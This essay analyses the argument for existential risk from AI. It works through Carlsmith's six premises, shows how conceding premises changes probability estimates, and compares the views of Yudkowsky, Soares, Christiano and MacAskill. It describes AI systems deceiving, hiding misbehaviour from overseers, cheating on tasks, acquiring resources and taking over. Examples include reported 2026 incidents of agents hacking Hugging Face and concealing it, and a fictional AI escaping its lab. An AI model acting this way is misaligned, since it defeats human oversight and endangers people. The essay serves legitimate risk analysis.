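# Which premises of the argument for AI existential risk are disputed, and how concessions change the estimates

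## The argument for AI catastrophe and what it means to concede a step

The argument for existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is that people may build AI systems more capable than themselves, fail to give those systems the aims they intended, and permanently lose control of the world to them. An existential catastrophe usually means human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, among others, published versions of the argument between 2008 and 2019. For years it interested few people outside a small circle of philosophers and AI researchers, but it has since reached a much wider audience. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from the AI company Anthropic, accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios'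 *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

The argument has several steps, and it fails if any one of them is false. One sceptic may agree that powerful AI is coming and will be hard to control, but still expect humans to shut it down before it does much harm. Another may think that a hostile system would take over easily, but that nobody is likely to build one. Each accepts the step that the other rejects. So it helps to ask which steps each party concedes, and how conceding them changes its estimate of the risk.

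### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote the version of the argument that most critics have answered. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) divides the argument into six premises and assigns a probability to each. Others have since used this scheme as a reference point. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a table matching its claims to Carlsmith's, and Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, treat power-seeking as one of two influential arguments for catastrophic risk.

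Power-seeking here means gaining or keeping resources, influence or freedom from shutdown as a means to some other aim. An AI system that plans ahead and understands its situation may work out that it will achieve more of almost any aim with more computers, more money and nobody able to switch it off. The danger comes from combining this incentive with misalignment, meaning aims that the system's makers did not intend and would not accept. Carlsmith compares this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist being cleaned up. A misaligned system that sought power would resist, and might be cleverer than the people trying to stop it.

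All six premises concern events before 2070, a date Carlsmith chose because many readers could expect to live to see it.

The argument's first premise, about timelines, is that by 2070 it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. These systems would also make and carry out plans, using a model of the world good enough to represent what would follow if they gained or lost power over people. Carlsmith put the probability of this premise at 65%, drawing on forecasts current in 2021, and thought that a figure below 10% would be "weirdly confident". This estimate is now more dated than any other in the argument. By September 2026 Axios was describing "breathtaking leaps" over a single year in AI's autonomy, its hacking ability and its usefulness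 for AI research, so a critic who grants the timelines premise now concedes much less than in 2021.

The next premise is that, if such systems are feasible, there will be strong incentives to build them (80%). Planning and an understanding of the world are useful for many tasks, and they may also emerge without developers intending it as systems become more sophisticated. The remaining 20% mostly reflects the possibility that collections of narrow tools will be used instead. Translating a text or classifying a protein, for example, does not seem to require a system that plans.

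Carlsmith's alignment difficulty premise, at 40%, is a comparative claim, which critics often miss. It says that building systems that would not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy. Only the situations a system meets count, so a flaw that is never triggered does not matter. One reason to accept the premise is that current training methods select for good measured behaviour, while developers neither directly control nor understand the aims that produce it. On the other side, Carlsmith thought that penalising visible power-seeking during training might do much to prevent it, and that ordinary testing would expose many problems. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be aligned, but only if it cared about being deployed, gained enough from deployment, and escaped detection by people looking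 for such pretence.

If alignment is hard in this sense, some deployed systems may seek power in ways that together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage, at 2021 prices. Carlsmith gave these high-impact failures a 65% probability. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid such a loss. Carlsmith doubted that all of them would, because they vary widely in caution and those who hold back risk falling behind.

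Disempowerment is the step from a very expensive disaster to humans losing control of the world to AI systems, whether or not anyone is killed. Carlsmith gave this step a 40% probability. By this stage, people would know what they were facing and would be fighting back with help from other AI systems. But they would also have already failed to correct the problem several times.

The final premise is that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives this 95% rather than 100% because he defines catastrophe by how much of the future's value is lost, and there is a small chance that the AI systems in charge would create a good future. The more usual definition counts any permanent loss of human control as an existential catastrophe, which makes the premise true by definition.

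### Multiplying the premises

Each of these figures is a conditional probability, the chance that something is true given that something else is. The 40% for disempowerment is the chance that AI disempowers humanity given that systems of the relevant kind exist, that people have strong incentives to build them, that alignment has proved hard, and that misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. A reader who finds 40% far too high may be judging it as the overall chance of disempowerment, without assuming these conditions.

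The rule for combining such figures is that the probability of A and B together equals the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Longer chains work in the same way. Imagine 1,000 possible futures. The relevant systems become feasible in 650 of them, and there are strong incentives to build them in 520 of those. Alignment proves hard in 208 of the 520, and in about 135 of the 208 the high-impact failures follow. Humanity loses control in 54 futures, and in 51 the loss is a catastrophe. This is Carlsmith's result, which he rounded to 5%:

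0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The order of the premises matters because each probability is conditional on the premises before it. In a shorter version of the argument that leaves out incentives, Carlsmith put alignment difficulty at 35% instead of 40%. He reasoned that a flawed system is less likely to look worth deploying when there is little demand for such systems.

Carlsmith did not claim much precision for the total. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also regarded the product as a lower bound, since AI systems could take over by routes that skip one of the steps, and was inclined to add a percentage point or two to account for them. Some critics go further and argue that multiplying many stages biases the answer downwards. In May 2022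 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, without new figures for the separate premises. He made a stronger statement in November 2025 in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, giving a "double-digit" probability that AI destroys the entire future of the human species. That figure has no deadline and is not restricted to power-seeking, so it cannot simply be read as an update of the 5%.

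### What a concession does to the total

To concede a premise is to grant, wholly or in part, a step that one's own side has reason to resist. If a person who gives a premise probability *p* then grants it in full, its factor in the product rises from *p* to 1, which multiplies the total by 1/*p*. With Carlsmith's numbers, granting timelines multiplies the total by 1/0.65, or about 1.5, and raises it from 5.1% to 7.9%. Granting incentives as well multiplies it by 1/0.80 and raises it to 9.9%. Together, the two concessions nearly double the original estimate, though neither concerns whether AI will be misaligned or dangerous.

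The last two columns of the table are illustrations calculated from Carlsmith's figures. They show how the estimate changes when someone who starts from his numbers grants one premise in full and leaves the others unchanged.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Total multiplied by | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 1.54 | 7.9% |
| Incentives | 80% | 1.25 | 6.4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 2.50 | 12.8% |
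| High-impact failures | 65% | 1.54 | 7.9% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 2.50 | 12.8% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 1.05 | 5.4% |

Granting a premise that was already near 100% adds almost nothing to the overall estimate. Granting that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, for example, raises it by three tenths of a percentage point. The estimate changes much more when a person grants a step they seriously doubt, but those are naturally the steps they are least willing to grant.

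The rule also explains how a critic can concede a lot and barely change their estimate. Suppose a critic agrees with Carlsmith on everything except alignment difficulty, which they put at 4%. Their total is about 0.5%. Granting timelines multiplies this by the same 1.5 as before, which raises it only to 0.8%. Even if they granted every other premise, their total would only reach 4%, because a product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor. For this critic, alignment difficulty is the crux, the question whose answer would substantially change the overall estimate.

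Most real concessions are partial. If a critic changes the probability of a premise from *p* to *q*, their overall estimate is multiplied by *q*/*p*. The same critic would therefore double their estimate by moving from 4% to 8% on alignment difficulty, a change that might seem trivial to an onlooker.

People often grant a step "for the sake of argument" without believing it, which changes no one's estimate. The rule also works only if whatever persuaded someone to concede a step bears on that premise alone, which may be false. A run of alarming incidents might raise the total by convincing a critic that alignment is hard, but also lower it by convincing governments to act, which would make high-impact failures less likely.

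### Concessions by the worried side

Critics who concede premises about timelines or incentives raise their own estimates of the risk. People who are worried about AI also make concessions, most often about takeoff and warning shots, and these may lower their estimates.

Takeoff is AI's progress from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts years and has visible intermediate stages, while a fast one takes days to months. Early discussions of AI risk often assumed a fast takeoff, frequently with a single system improving itself until it dominated the world. Carlsmith pointed out that progress can be fast and still continue an earlier trend, and that it can be fast without leaving any one company or system far ahead of the rest. His argument does not assume a fast takeoff, a break from earlier trends, or a single dominant system, so showing that takeoff will be slow would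 not refute any of his premises.

The concession may still lower someone's estimate, and how far depends on how much of their worry is about speed. Suppose a person thinks fast and slow takeoff are equally likely, and puts the probability of disempowerment at 60% if takeoff is fast and 20% if it is slow. Their overall figure for the premise is the average, 40%, the same as Carlsmith's. If they now grant that takeoff will be slow, that figure falls to 20%, and a total of 5.1% falls to 2.6%. A person whose two figures were 42% and 38% would also start at 40%, but the same concession would lower their total only to 4.9%.

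A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that reveals a danger while it can still be corrected. Carlsmith's examples include early systems that lie to people, break out of the environments meant to contain them, or acquire resources without permission. If such incidents come first, people may respond in time. Carlsmith already expected "a good number of warning shots" before any really damaging failure, and gave this as one reason for leaving a 35% chance that no such failure occurs. Lowering his 5% estimate because there will be warnings therefore counts the same consideration twice.

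### Why estimates of p(doom) are hard to compare

P(doom) is a half-joking term for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The same article lists estimates as high as 99.99%, from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone offering such numbers is "just making a wild guess".

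Estimates of roughly similar size can refer to different outcomes and periods. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is over 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". In May 2022, Carlsmith put the chance of disempowerment by misaligned, power-seeking AI before 2070 at more than 10%. Hubinger's estimate covers the narrowest outcome and the shortest period, so it may well be the most pessimistic of the three, although the number is not the largest. Amodei specified neither an outcome nor a date, and his phrase could also cover people using AI to make weapons, which Carlsmith's estimate excludes.

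An estimate for one outcome can sometimes be converted into an estimate for another, but this requires a further guess. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* puts the chance of literal human extinction at around 25% if misaligned AI takes over, and expects about half of the people then living to die. Someone who accepts the 25% figure and puts the chance of takeover at 20% should put the chance of extinction from takeover at 5%. Those two figures would look like a fourfold disagreement if separate headlines quoted them. Differing deadlines distort comparisons just as badly. For example, a constant risk of 10% per decade would add up to about 34% over four decades. Few people expect the risk to stay constant, which makes it harder to convert an estimate for one date into an estimate for another.

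Some statements that sound like estimates are conditionals. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that if people build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. His statement gives no probability that they will build it that way. Hubinger also qualified his warning. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reported that he considers the risk from present models low and worries about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. A critic who replies that today's chatbots are harmless is therefore making a point Hubinger has already conceded.

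Once we distinguish outcomes, causes and deadlines, most of the dispute is among four positions. Those who think catastrophe is nearly certain hold that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, every later step will follow almost automatically. Those who think the risk is serious but far from certain accept each step as a real possibility, and assign middling probabilities to alignment being difficult and to AI disempowering humanity. Those who expect powerful AI not to be misaligned usually accept the premises about timelines and incentives, but think ordinary training methods will probably make it safe, which is known as alignment by default. Those who doubt that AI could take over may even accept that some systems will be misaligned, but deny that such systems would ever gain enough power to defeat the people, institutions and other machines opposing them.

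## The view that catastrophe is nearly certain

The best-known people who think catastrophe is nearly certain are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and Soares is its president. They make their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. "It" is superintelligence. Their full claim, which Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* quotes, is narrower than the title because it covers only superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques".

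Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone if someone built it, but less certain that anyone will. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) called the death of everyone on Earth "the most likely outcome" of building smarter-than-human AI in this way. On a podcast in October 2026, he gave a more than 50% chance "that we don't have a decade" but said he did not think the outcome inevitable, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. These statements are consistent. For example, someone who was 95% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, and who saw a 55% chance of its arriving within ten years, would put the chance of extinction by then at 52%.

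Their main hope is that governments will stop it from being built. Yudkowsky had largely given up on a technical solution by April 2022, when he wrote in a post that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". Kraus (2025) mentions the post in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

### How training would produce aims that nobody chose

The argument begins with the claim, made in MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), that there is no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. In about a year, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professional Go players to never losing one against the best. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. The width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain, but a company can make an AI bigger by connecting more chips. AI systems might also help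 improve AI, which would speed up further improvements.

The next step in the argument is about the system's aims, which engineers do not write into it directly. They train it by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to billions of numbers inside the system, each in the direction that improves its score. This selects for behaviour, and many different aims can produce the same behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. It might come to care about moving its arm smoothly, approving looks, bright colours or, most likely, a jumble of such things. Any of these would get the barn painted. If the AI later became much cleverer, it could find better ways to satisfy these aims, possibly without painting barns.

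Proponents of this view cite human evolution as their main evidence. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on more of their genes, but it gave them a liking for sex and for sweet, fatty food, which at the time tended to lead to more descendants, rather than a wish to pass on genes. Once humans were clever enough to remake their surroundings, they kept those likings and invented contraception and ice cream. In the same way, an AI's aims might match its makers' wishes throughout training and diverge when it has more options.

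Critics of the analogy say developers have much more control than evolution did. The AI researcher Quintin Pope, in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, points out that evolution could not select against wanting ice cream because there was none in the ancestral environment. Developers can present an AI with the equivalent of ice cream and penalise it for taking any. Today's models also learn about human values directly from their training data, whereas our ancestors knew nothing about genetic fitness. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* instead compares training an AI to breeding animals for a trait. A breeder who wants docile dogs can watch how each generation behaves and breed the most docile ones.

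Yudkowsky thinks that gradient descent is blunter than natural selection, which would make aligning AI even harder. Pope disputes this too. A fictional pessimist in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* defends the comparison with evolution more modestly. Evolution is our only example of an optimising process that produced a general intelligence, and its differences from gradient descent may not affect the lesson. This seems a fair reason to take the danger seriously, but a single example can show only that an outcome is possible, not that it is nearly certain. The breeding analogy is also incomplete, since no breeder has had to plan for a dog cleverer than the breeder. Developers can penalise a bad choice only if they can present the AI with that choice during training, and a superintelligence would have options that nobody had thought of.

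The events of 2026 are some evidence for this step. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and many of them tried to hide what they had done. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, describe swarms of agents that summer working together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources and internet access. Nobody at OpenAI chose those behaviours, so the incidents show that training can produce results its developers did not intend. But an agent that cheats to complete its task is pursuing something close to what its training rewarded, so the incidents are weaker evidence that training produces the strange and lasting aims the book describes.

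### Why those aims would leave no room for humans

An AI seeking power would have reason to kill people even if it didn't hate them, because they use energy and materials it could put to other purposes, and they might get in its way. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect a superintelligence to wipe out humanity while pursuing other goals, unless it cares about people in just the right way. They expect that it won't, because they think training gives only loose control over what an AI cares about.

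Soares adds that destruction is easier than protection. People trying to use AI to make the world safe would have to stop every other dangerous system and leave humanity in charge of a good future. An AI indifferent to humanity could take much cruder measures.

Many people who worry about AI reject the last part of this step. Redwood Research estimates a roughly 25% chance of extinction if misaligned AI takes over, which implies that most takeovers would leave some people alive. An AI that cared about humans only slightly might spare them a small share of its resources. Human survival would contradict the book's title, but not the claim that superintelligence would cause an existential catastrophe.

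### Why alignment would have to work the first time

Engineers usually make things safe by testing them, watching them fail and fixing them. Yudkowsky and Soares think this method will not work when it matters most. Their supplement, which a commenter quotes under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, divides the development of AI into Before and After. Before, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, so people survive their mistakes. After, it could do both. Developers have to align the AI Before, and the alignment has to hold After, in conditions that no one could safely test.

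The supplement argues that a weak AI's good behaviour is poor evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. Suppose you are thinking of making a co-worker called Bob dictator of your country, and you first try him out as the mock dictator of a town. The townspeople can still beat Bob up or refuse him the job, so his good behaviour tells you little about what he would do with an army. A weak AI likewise has no realistic chance of taking over. Developers could try to trick it into thinking that it does, but they don't have a good enough theory of how the AI thinks to know whether the trick has worked. They also lack a theory of how minds change as they grow, which they would need to apply the result to a superintelligence.

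One commenter on *A non-review* gives a good reply to the Before and After argument, pointing out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A change of conditions makes failure likely only if the conditions differ in a way that matters, and the argument does not show that they do.

Another commenter, an alignment researcher, doubts that there will be a single great leap. The researcher expects companies to deploy a long series of Bobs, first as interns, then as managers, and perhaps eventually as mayors of real towns. If some of these systems had hostile aims, they would have to hide them perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. The researcher thinks failures of growing size along the way are much more likely, and that if humanity failed, it would be because it "had many shots and missed them all". But the researcher grants that AI systems embedded throughout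 the economy could cause extinction if they all turned malicious at once.

Defenders of the book answer that even if AI improves in small steps, it still goes from being unable to win to being able to. As one puts it, "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." Developers may fix every deception they catch and improve their monitoring each time, but they can't run the final test of that monitoring until the AI can really win, and they can't repeat the test if the monitoring fails. A sufficiently clever AI would also have good reason not to reveal its intentions early. The researcher replied that the tendency to deceive would probably change gradually from one model to the next, so people would notice it in models too clumsy to conceal it.

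Both sides can accept that no earlier test will fully reproduce the real situation, but they disagree about how much the earlier tests reveal. The supplement compares alignment to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot recall for repairs, and concedes that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try when they have strong theories and robust tools. The lack of a second chance is therefore not enough to make failure nearly certain. The pessimism also depends on the judgement that AI researchers understand their systems far too poorly to succeed on the first try.

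Evidence could change that judgement. One commenter sympathetic to the book asks for models that almost never lie in their written reasoning, delete whole codebases or otherwise fail existing safety tests. The commenter would also accept a complete understanding of GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model by present standards, but even this would only make the commenter more hopeful and probably would not change the overall verdict.

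### What Yudkowsky and Soares admit they do not know

Yudkowsky and Soares concede more than their title suggests. They do not claim to know when superintelligence will arrive, what it would want or how it would win. MIRI would not rule out superintelligence within a year or two, but would be only "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. The book tells the story of an AI called Sable that escapes its laboratory, copies itself onto machines nobody is watching and eventually releases a virus. They present the story as fiction, and Soares told the podcast that he expects a real escape would move faster.

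The technology is equally uncertain. In an exchange with Soares, Carlsmith said that stories of AI takeover are harder to tell without nanotechnology, biotechnology or almost unlimited hacking. Soares replied that these, together with undiscovered physics and the direct manipulation of human minds, were easily enough.

They think none of this affects the result. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) calls the loss of control over superhuman AI the "one easy call" in a future that is otherwise hard to predict. Soares compares this to predicting the outcome of a chess game against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. He is sure Carlsen would win, but less sure which piece would deliver checkmate.

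Chess players can put a number on that confidence. The Elo rating system predicts a player's average score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, from the number of points *D* by which the opponent's rating is higher:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Under the Elo formula, a chess player rated 800 points below an opponent should score about 1%. The formula works without any information about openings or tactics because players have recorded a vast number of games between unequal opponents, and because a stronger player adapts. If the amateur avoids one trap, Carlsen will set another, so the amateur loses in most of the ways the game could go.

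*Book review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the book's other comparison, an ice cube in hot water. Nobody can predict the path of each molecule, but the ice will melt. Here too, the paths lead to the same outcome for a reason, which physicists have tested thoroughly.

Without such a reason, not knowing how events will unfold should make us less sure how they will end. A long list of possible routes to disaster is alarming, but it doesn't show that one of them will be taken. In 1960 someone might have felt certain that the nuclear arms race would end in nuclear war, through an accident, a false alarm or a crisis that got out of hand. But people on both sides were trying to block those routes, and more than sixty years later the war has not happened.

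If a hostile superintelligence already existed, chess would be a reasonable comparison, with two reservations. First, nobody has measured an AI's strength at taking over the world as tournaments measure strength at chess. Second, humans would start with the armies, factories and power stations, which is more like playing Carlsen with an extra queen. A large enough advantage in intelligence might overcome that.

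A more serious limit of the analogy is that Carlsen intends to win, whereas critics dispute whether training would produce an AI that wanted to defeat us. Chess therefore supports the premise that misaligned AI could disempower humanity, but not the premise that alignment is difficult. To support the latter, Yudkowsky and Soares have to rely on evolution and on the lack of a second chance, and both arguments are far less reliable than a chess rating.

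### Soares's numbers

Soares gave figures for the separate steps when he reviewed Carlsmith's 2021 report. His *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* use a shorter version of the argument, which omits incentives and combines the later premises. He put timelines at 85%. Given that, he put the difficulty of alignment at about 95%, and given both, he put the chance that misaligned systems would cause an existential catastrophe at about 95% as well:

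0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

He thought even 77% was somewhat too low, partly because catastrophe could happen in ways the three premises don't cover, and partly because he distrusts estimates that multiply the probabilities of many steps. Like Carlsmith's, his estimates are for catastrophe by 2070 and were made several years before the book.

Carlsmith's total for the same version was about 5%. He gave 65% for timelines and 35% for alignment difficulty, which implies about 22% for the final step. He and Soares were fairly close on timelines. They disagreed most about what would happen once people had built misaligned AI and found it hard to fix. Soares expected governments and companies to respond poorly, even after warning shots.

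Soares put the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 23%, and 15 points of that came from the possibility that the relevant AI would not be feasible by 2070. If he had granted the timelines premise in full, his estimate of the chance of catastrophe would have risen to about 90%.

Carlsmith then asked how the numbers would change if human-level AI came after 2070, and Soares replied that the odds would be much better. This qualifies the claim that uncertainty about the date does not affect the outcome. A delay would not make a misaligned superintelligence any less dangerous, but it would give researchers time to replace the current techniques, and the book's prediction applies only to AI built with them.

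## The view that the risk is serious but far from certain

Many people who work on AI safety accept much of what Yudkowsky and Soares say about the danger but do not share their confidence. In February 2026, 59 people at the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in the field, estimated the probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The median answer was 25%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. Nine people said 70% or more. The question did not mention AI, and people who choose to work on a danger tend to think it is large, so the survey is better evidence of how opinion varies within the field than of how big the risk is.

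People who hold this view think that every step of the argument could turn out either way, and that a chain of such steps can't lead to near-certainty. If each of five steps has a 90% chance of going wrong, the chance that they all do is 59%. If each has an 80% chance, it is 33%. For the overall chance to reach 95%, the chances of the individual steps would have to average about 99%.

### What Christiano grants Yudkowsky

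Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. In June 2022 he published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster. It has 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement.

Christiano agrees that there is a good chance that AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He expects the world to become unrecognisable within years, possibly months, of AI's first large effects. He doubts that people will agree on the danger before it arrives, or that they will respond sensibly if they do. In 2019 he thought it 50-50 whether humanity would respond well to such a challenge, and the COVID pandemic made him less confident that it would. He also agrees that no existing plan for aligning AI is likely to work without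 a lot of revision.

Christiano's main disagreement with Yudkowsky is about how much people can learn before the first critical try at alignment. He accepts that this try has to work, but says Yudkowsky often confuses this with the much stronger claim that people can learn nothing from earlier failures. He thinks researchers can build small models that show the same faults, including deception, and find out which remedies work. However, companies can sell useful AI without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to do this research or act on it. Christiano thinks this makes the institutional problem much harder, but the scientific problem only a little harder.

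Christiano also expects AI to be useful for alignment research before it could take over. By the time AI systems can double the pace of AI research, he thinks, they should be able to speed up alignment work too. Yudkowsky doubts that humans could tell whether an AI's proposed solution was any good. Christiano replies that in almost every field it is much easier to check an answer than to find one. He also argues that an AI could not easily hide its abilities until it had a chance to take over, because training favours systems that do impressive things.

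None of this shows that alignment is easy. Christiano says that people mostly don't know how hard it is because they have spent so little effort on it, and that MIRI's failure to solve some of the problems is weak evidence that nobody can. Alignment could succeed or fail in several ways. For example, if three independent approaches each had a 30% chance of working, the chance that all of them failed would be only 34%.

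### Christiano's estimates from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. Of this, 15 points came from systems built by humans and 7 from smarter systems that AI would build later. He expected most humans to die in about half of the takeovers. He added 9% for most humans dying in some other way soon after powerful AI arrived, such as in a more destructive war, and 15% for other irreversible mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia. This gave a total probability of 46% that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI. His p(doom) was therefore 11%, 22% or 46%, depending on whether "doom" means a takeover that kills most humans, any takeover, or any irreversible ruin of humanity's future.

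He warned readers not to take the figures too seriously, as he might say 33% one day and 66% the next. But his estimates imply that he expected people's efforts to remove more than two thirds of the risk of a takeover by the systems humans build. He put its probability at 15%, and would raise that to about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it.

Christiano's estimate of the chance of AI takeover has changed little since, although he has had reasons to revise it. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), recalls that Christiano gave a fast takeoff a 30% chance in 2018. In 2022 Christiano said he might raise this to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, which he later did. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he had given a 15% chance of powerful AI by 2030 and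 40% by 2040. By the summer of 2026 he thought the changes still needed to reach broadly superhuman AI would probably be no larger than those of the previous ten years.

Christiano gave his latest estimate in *Returning to ARC* (2026), which announced his return as head of the Alignment Research Center. He estimated a 20% to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and said his overall probability of takeover was similar.

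The post also describes how a takeover could happen without the strange, lasting aims that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. If developers penalise an AI whenever they catch it cheating, it may learn to cheat only where they can't catch it, and the surest way to avoid a penalty is to stop humans from detecting the problem or regaining control. Christiano thinks a model that hacks Hugging Face to earn a reward would only have to become cleverer, with nothing conceptually new, to try to take over the American government. If he is right, the incidents of 2026 are more worrying than they would be if takeover required an AI with strange aims of its own.

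A commenter asked Christiano how existing methods could have a 70% to 80% chance of not breaking down when he says today's models are not aligned with what people intend. Christiano explained that by "break down" he meant that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. A model can cheat and misbehave without the methods having broken down in this sense. He also thought it fairly likely that the methods could work in principle but that companies would apply them too badly to prevent a takeover.

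The two percentages are therefore similar partly by coincidence. The total adds together two routes to takeover:

P(takeover) = P(methods fail) × P(takeover | methods fail) + P(methods hold) × P(takeover | methods hold)

Suppose the methods have a 25% chance of failing, and that failure would lead to takeover 60% of the time rather than always, because people might still find a replacement in time. Failure of the methods then adds 15 percentage points to the risk of takeover. If the methods work but careless use of them leads to takeover 10% of the time, that adds another 7.5 points, for a total of 22.5%. Someone who became certain that the methods would work would lower this total to 10%, because they could still be used carelessly.

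### MacAskill's case for aligning AI in stages

Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, is more optimistic. He reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the autumn of 2025, and Bensinger's reply quotes much of the review. MacAskill's main complaint is that the book skips the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence. He thinks people could use vast amounts of AI labour during that period to help align each new generation of systems. They would align a system slightly weaker than a human, then work with it to align a slightly stronger one, and so on, rather than having to align a superintelligence by themselves.

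How much this helps depends partly on how long the period lasts. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years' worth of progress will happen in one year. He puts the chance of a much larger acceleration at 10% to 20%.

Bensinger doubts that the AI helpers would be much use. Alignment seems to need a new understanding of how intelligence works, and a system clever enough to provide it might also notice that its own aims differ from ours. A weaker system would fail to find it, or would be confidently wrong. This is a real difficulty, but there could be a range of ability in which systems are both useful and safe, and nobody has ruled that out. Bensinger predicts that humans and weak AI would make "basically none" of the necessary progress, but there is no agreed way to test that forecast in advance.

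MacAskill also thinks developers could make a misaligned AI less dangerous by making it averse to risk. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, in February 2026 that such an AI would be more likely to strike a deal with humans than to attempt a takeover. For example, an AI might have to choose between cooperating, which brings 30 units of resources for certain, and attempting a takeover, which brings 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. An AI that maximised its expected resources would attempt the takeover if its chance of success was above 30%. One that valued resources by their square root, a standard way to represent risk aversion, would do so only if its chance was above about 55%.

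The same example illustrates Bensinger's objection. As an AI becomes more capable, its chance of taking over successfully rises, and eventually even a cautious AI would prefer to take over. It might also decide that leaving humans in charge is riskier, since they could build a rival. So risk aversion could delay a takeover but is not a lasting safeguard.

In a comment under Bensinger's reply, MacAskill called the risk of AI takeover "high, but not extremely high (e.g. 1%-40%)". The range describes an outlook he thinks he shares with Christiano and several others, not the margin of error on one estimate. On a podcast, he put his own estimate at 1% to 10%, though he said it depended on the exact definition. He also worries that people will waste the future even if they solve alignment, for instance by letting a small group seize power. Much of his 2026 work, listed on Forethought's *William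 MacAskill* page, concerns the character companies should give their AI systems.

### An estimate of 2.6%

Neither MacAskill nor Christiano derives his total from a list of steps. A blogger who reviewed the book, and who shares MacAskill's outlook, did so with five:

- There is a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligent agents.
- Ordinary training has a 70% chance of making them safe enough, so a 30% chance of failing.
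- If it fails, more deliberate alignment work has a 70% chance of succeeding, which again leaves 30%.
- If that fails too, there is a 60% chance that a misaligned AI causes a near-miss and people shut AI development down, leaving 40%.
- If they don't, the AI has an 80% chance of being able to kill or disempower everyone.

0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80 ≈ 0.026

The 2.6% result covers extinction or disempowerment by misaligned AI. The blogger adds about 8% for AI causing such a catastrophe in other ways. The table shows how the 2.6% changes if we alter one judgement and leave the rest alone. One row alters both judgements about alignment. The altered results are illustrations, not the blogger's own figures.

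| Change | New total |
|---|---|
| Someone is certain to build superintelligent agents | 2.9% |
| Ordinary training is certain to fail | 8.6% |
| Deliberate alignment work is certain to fail | 8.6% |
| Both are certain to fail | 28.8% |
| Nobody shuts AI down after a near-miss | 6.5% |
| The chance of a shutdown is 50% | 3.2% |
| The AI is certain to be able to win | 3.2% |

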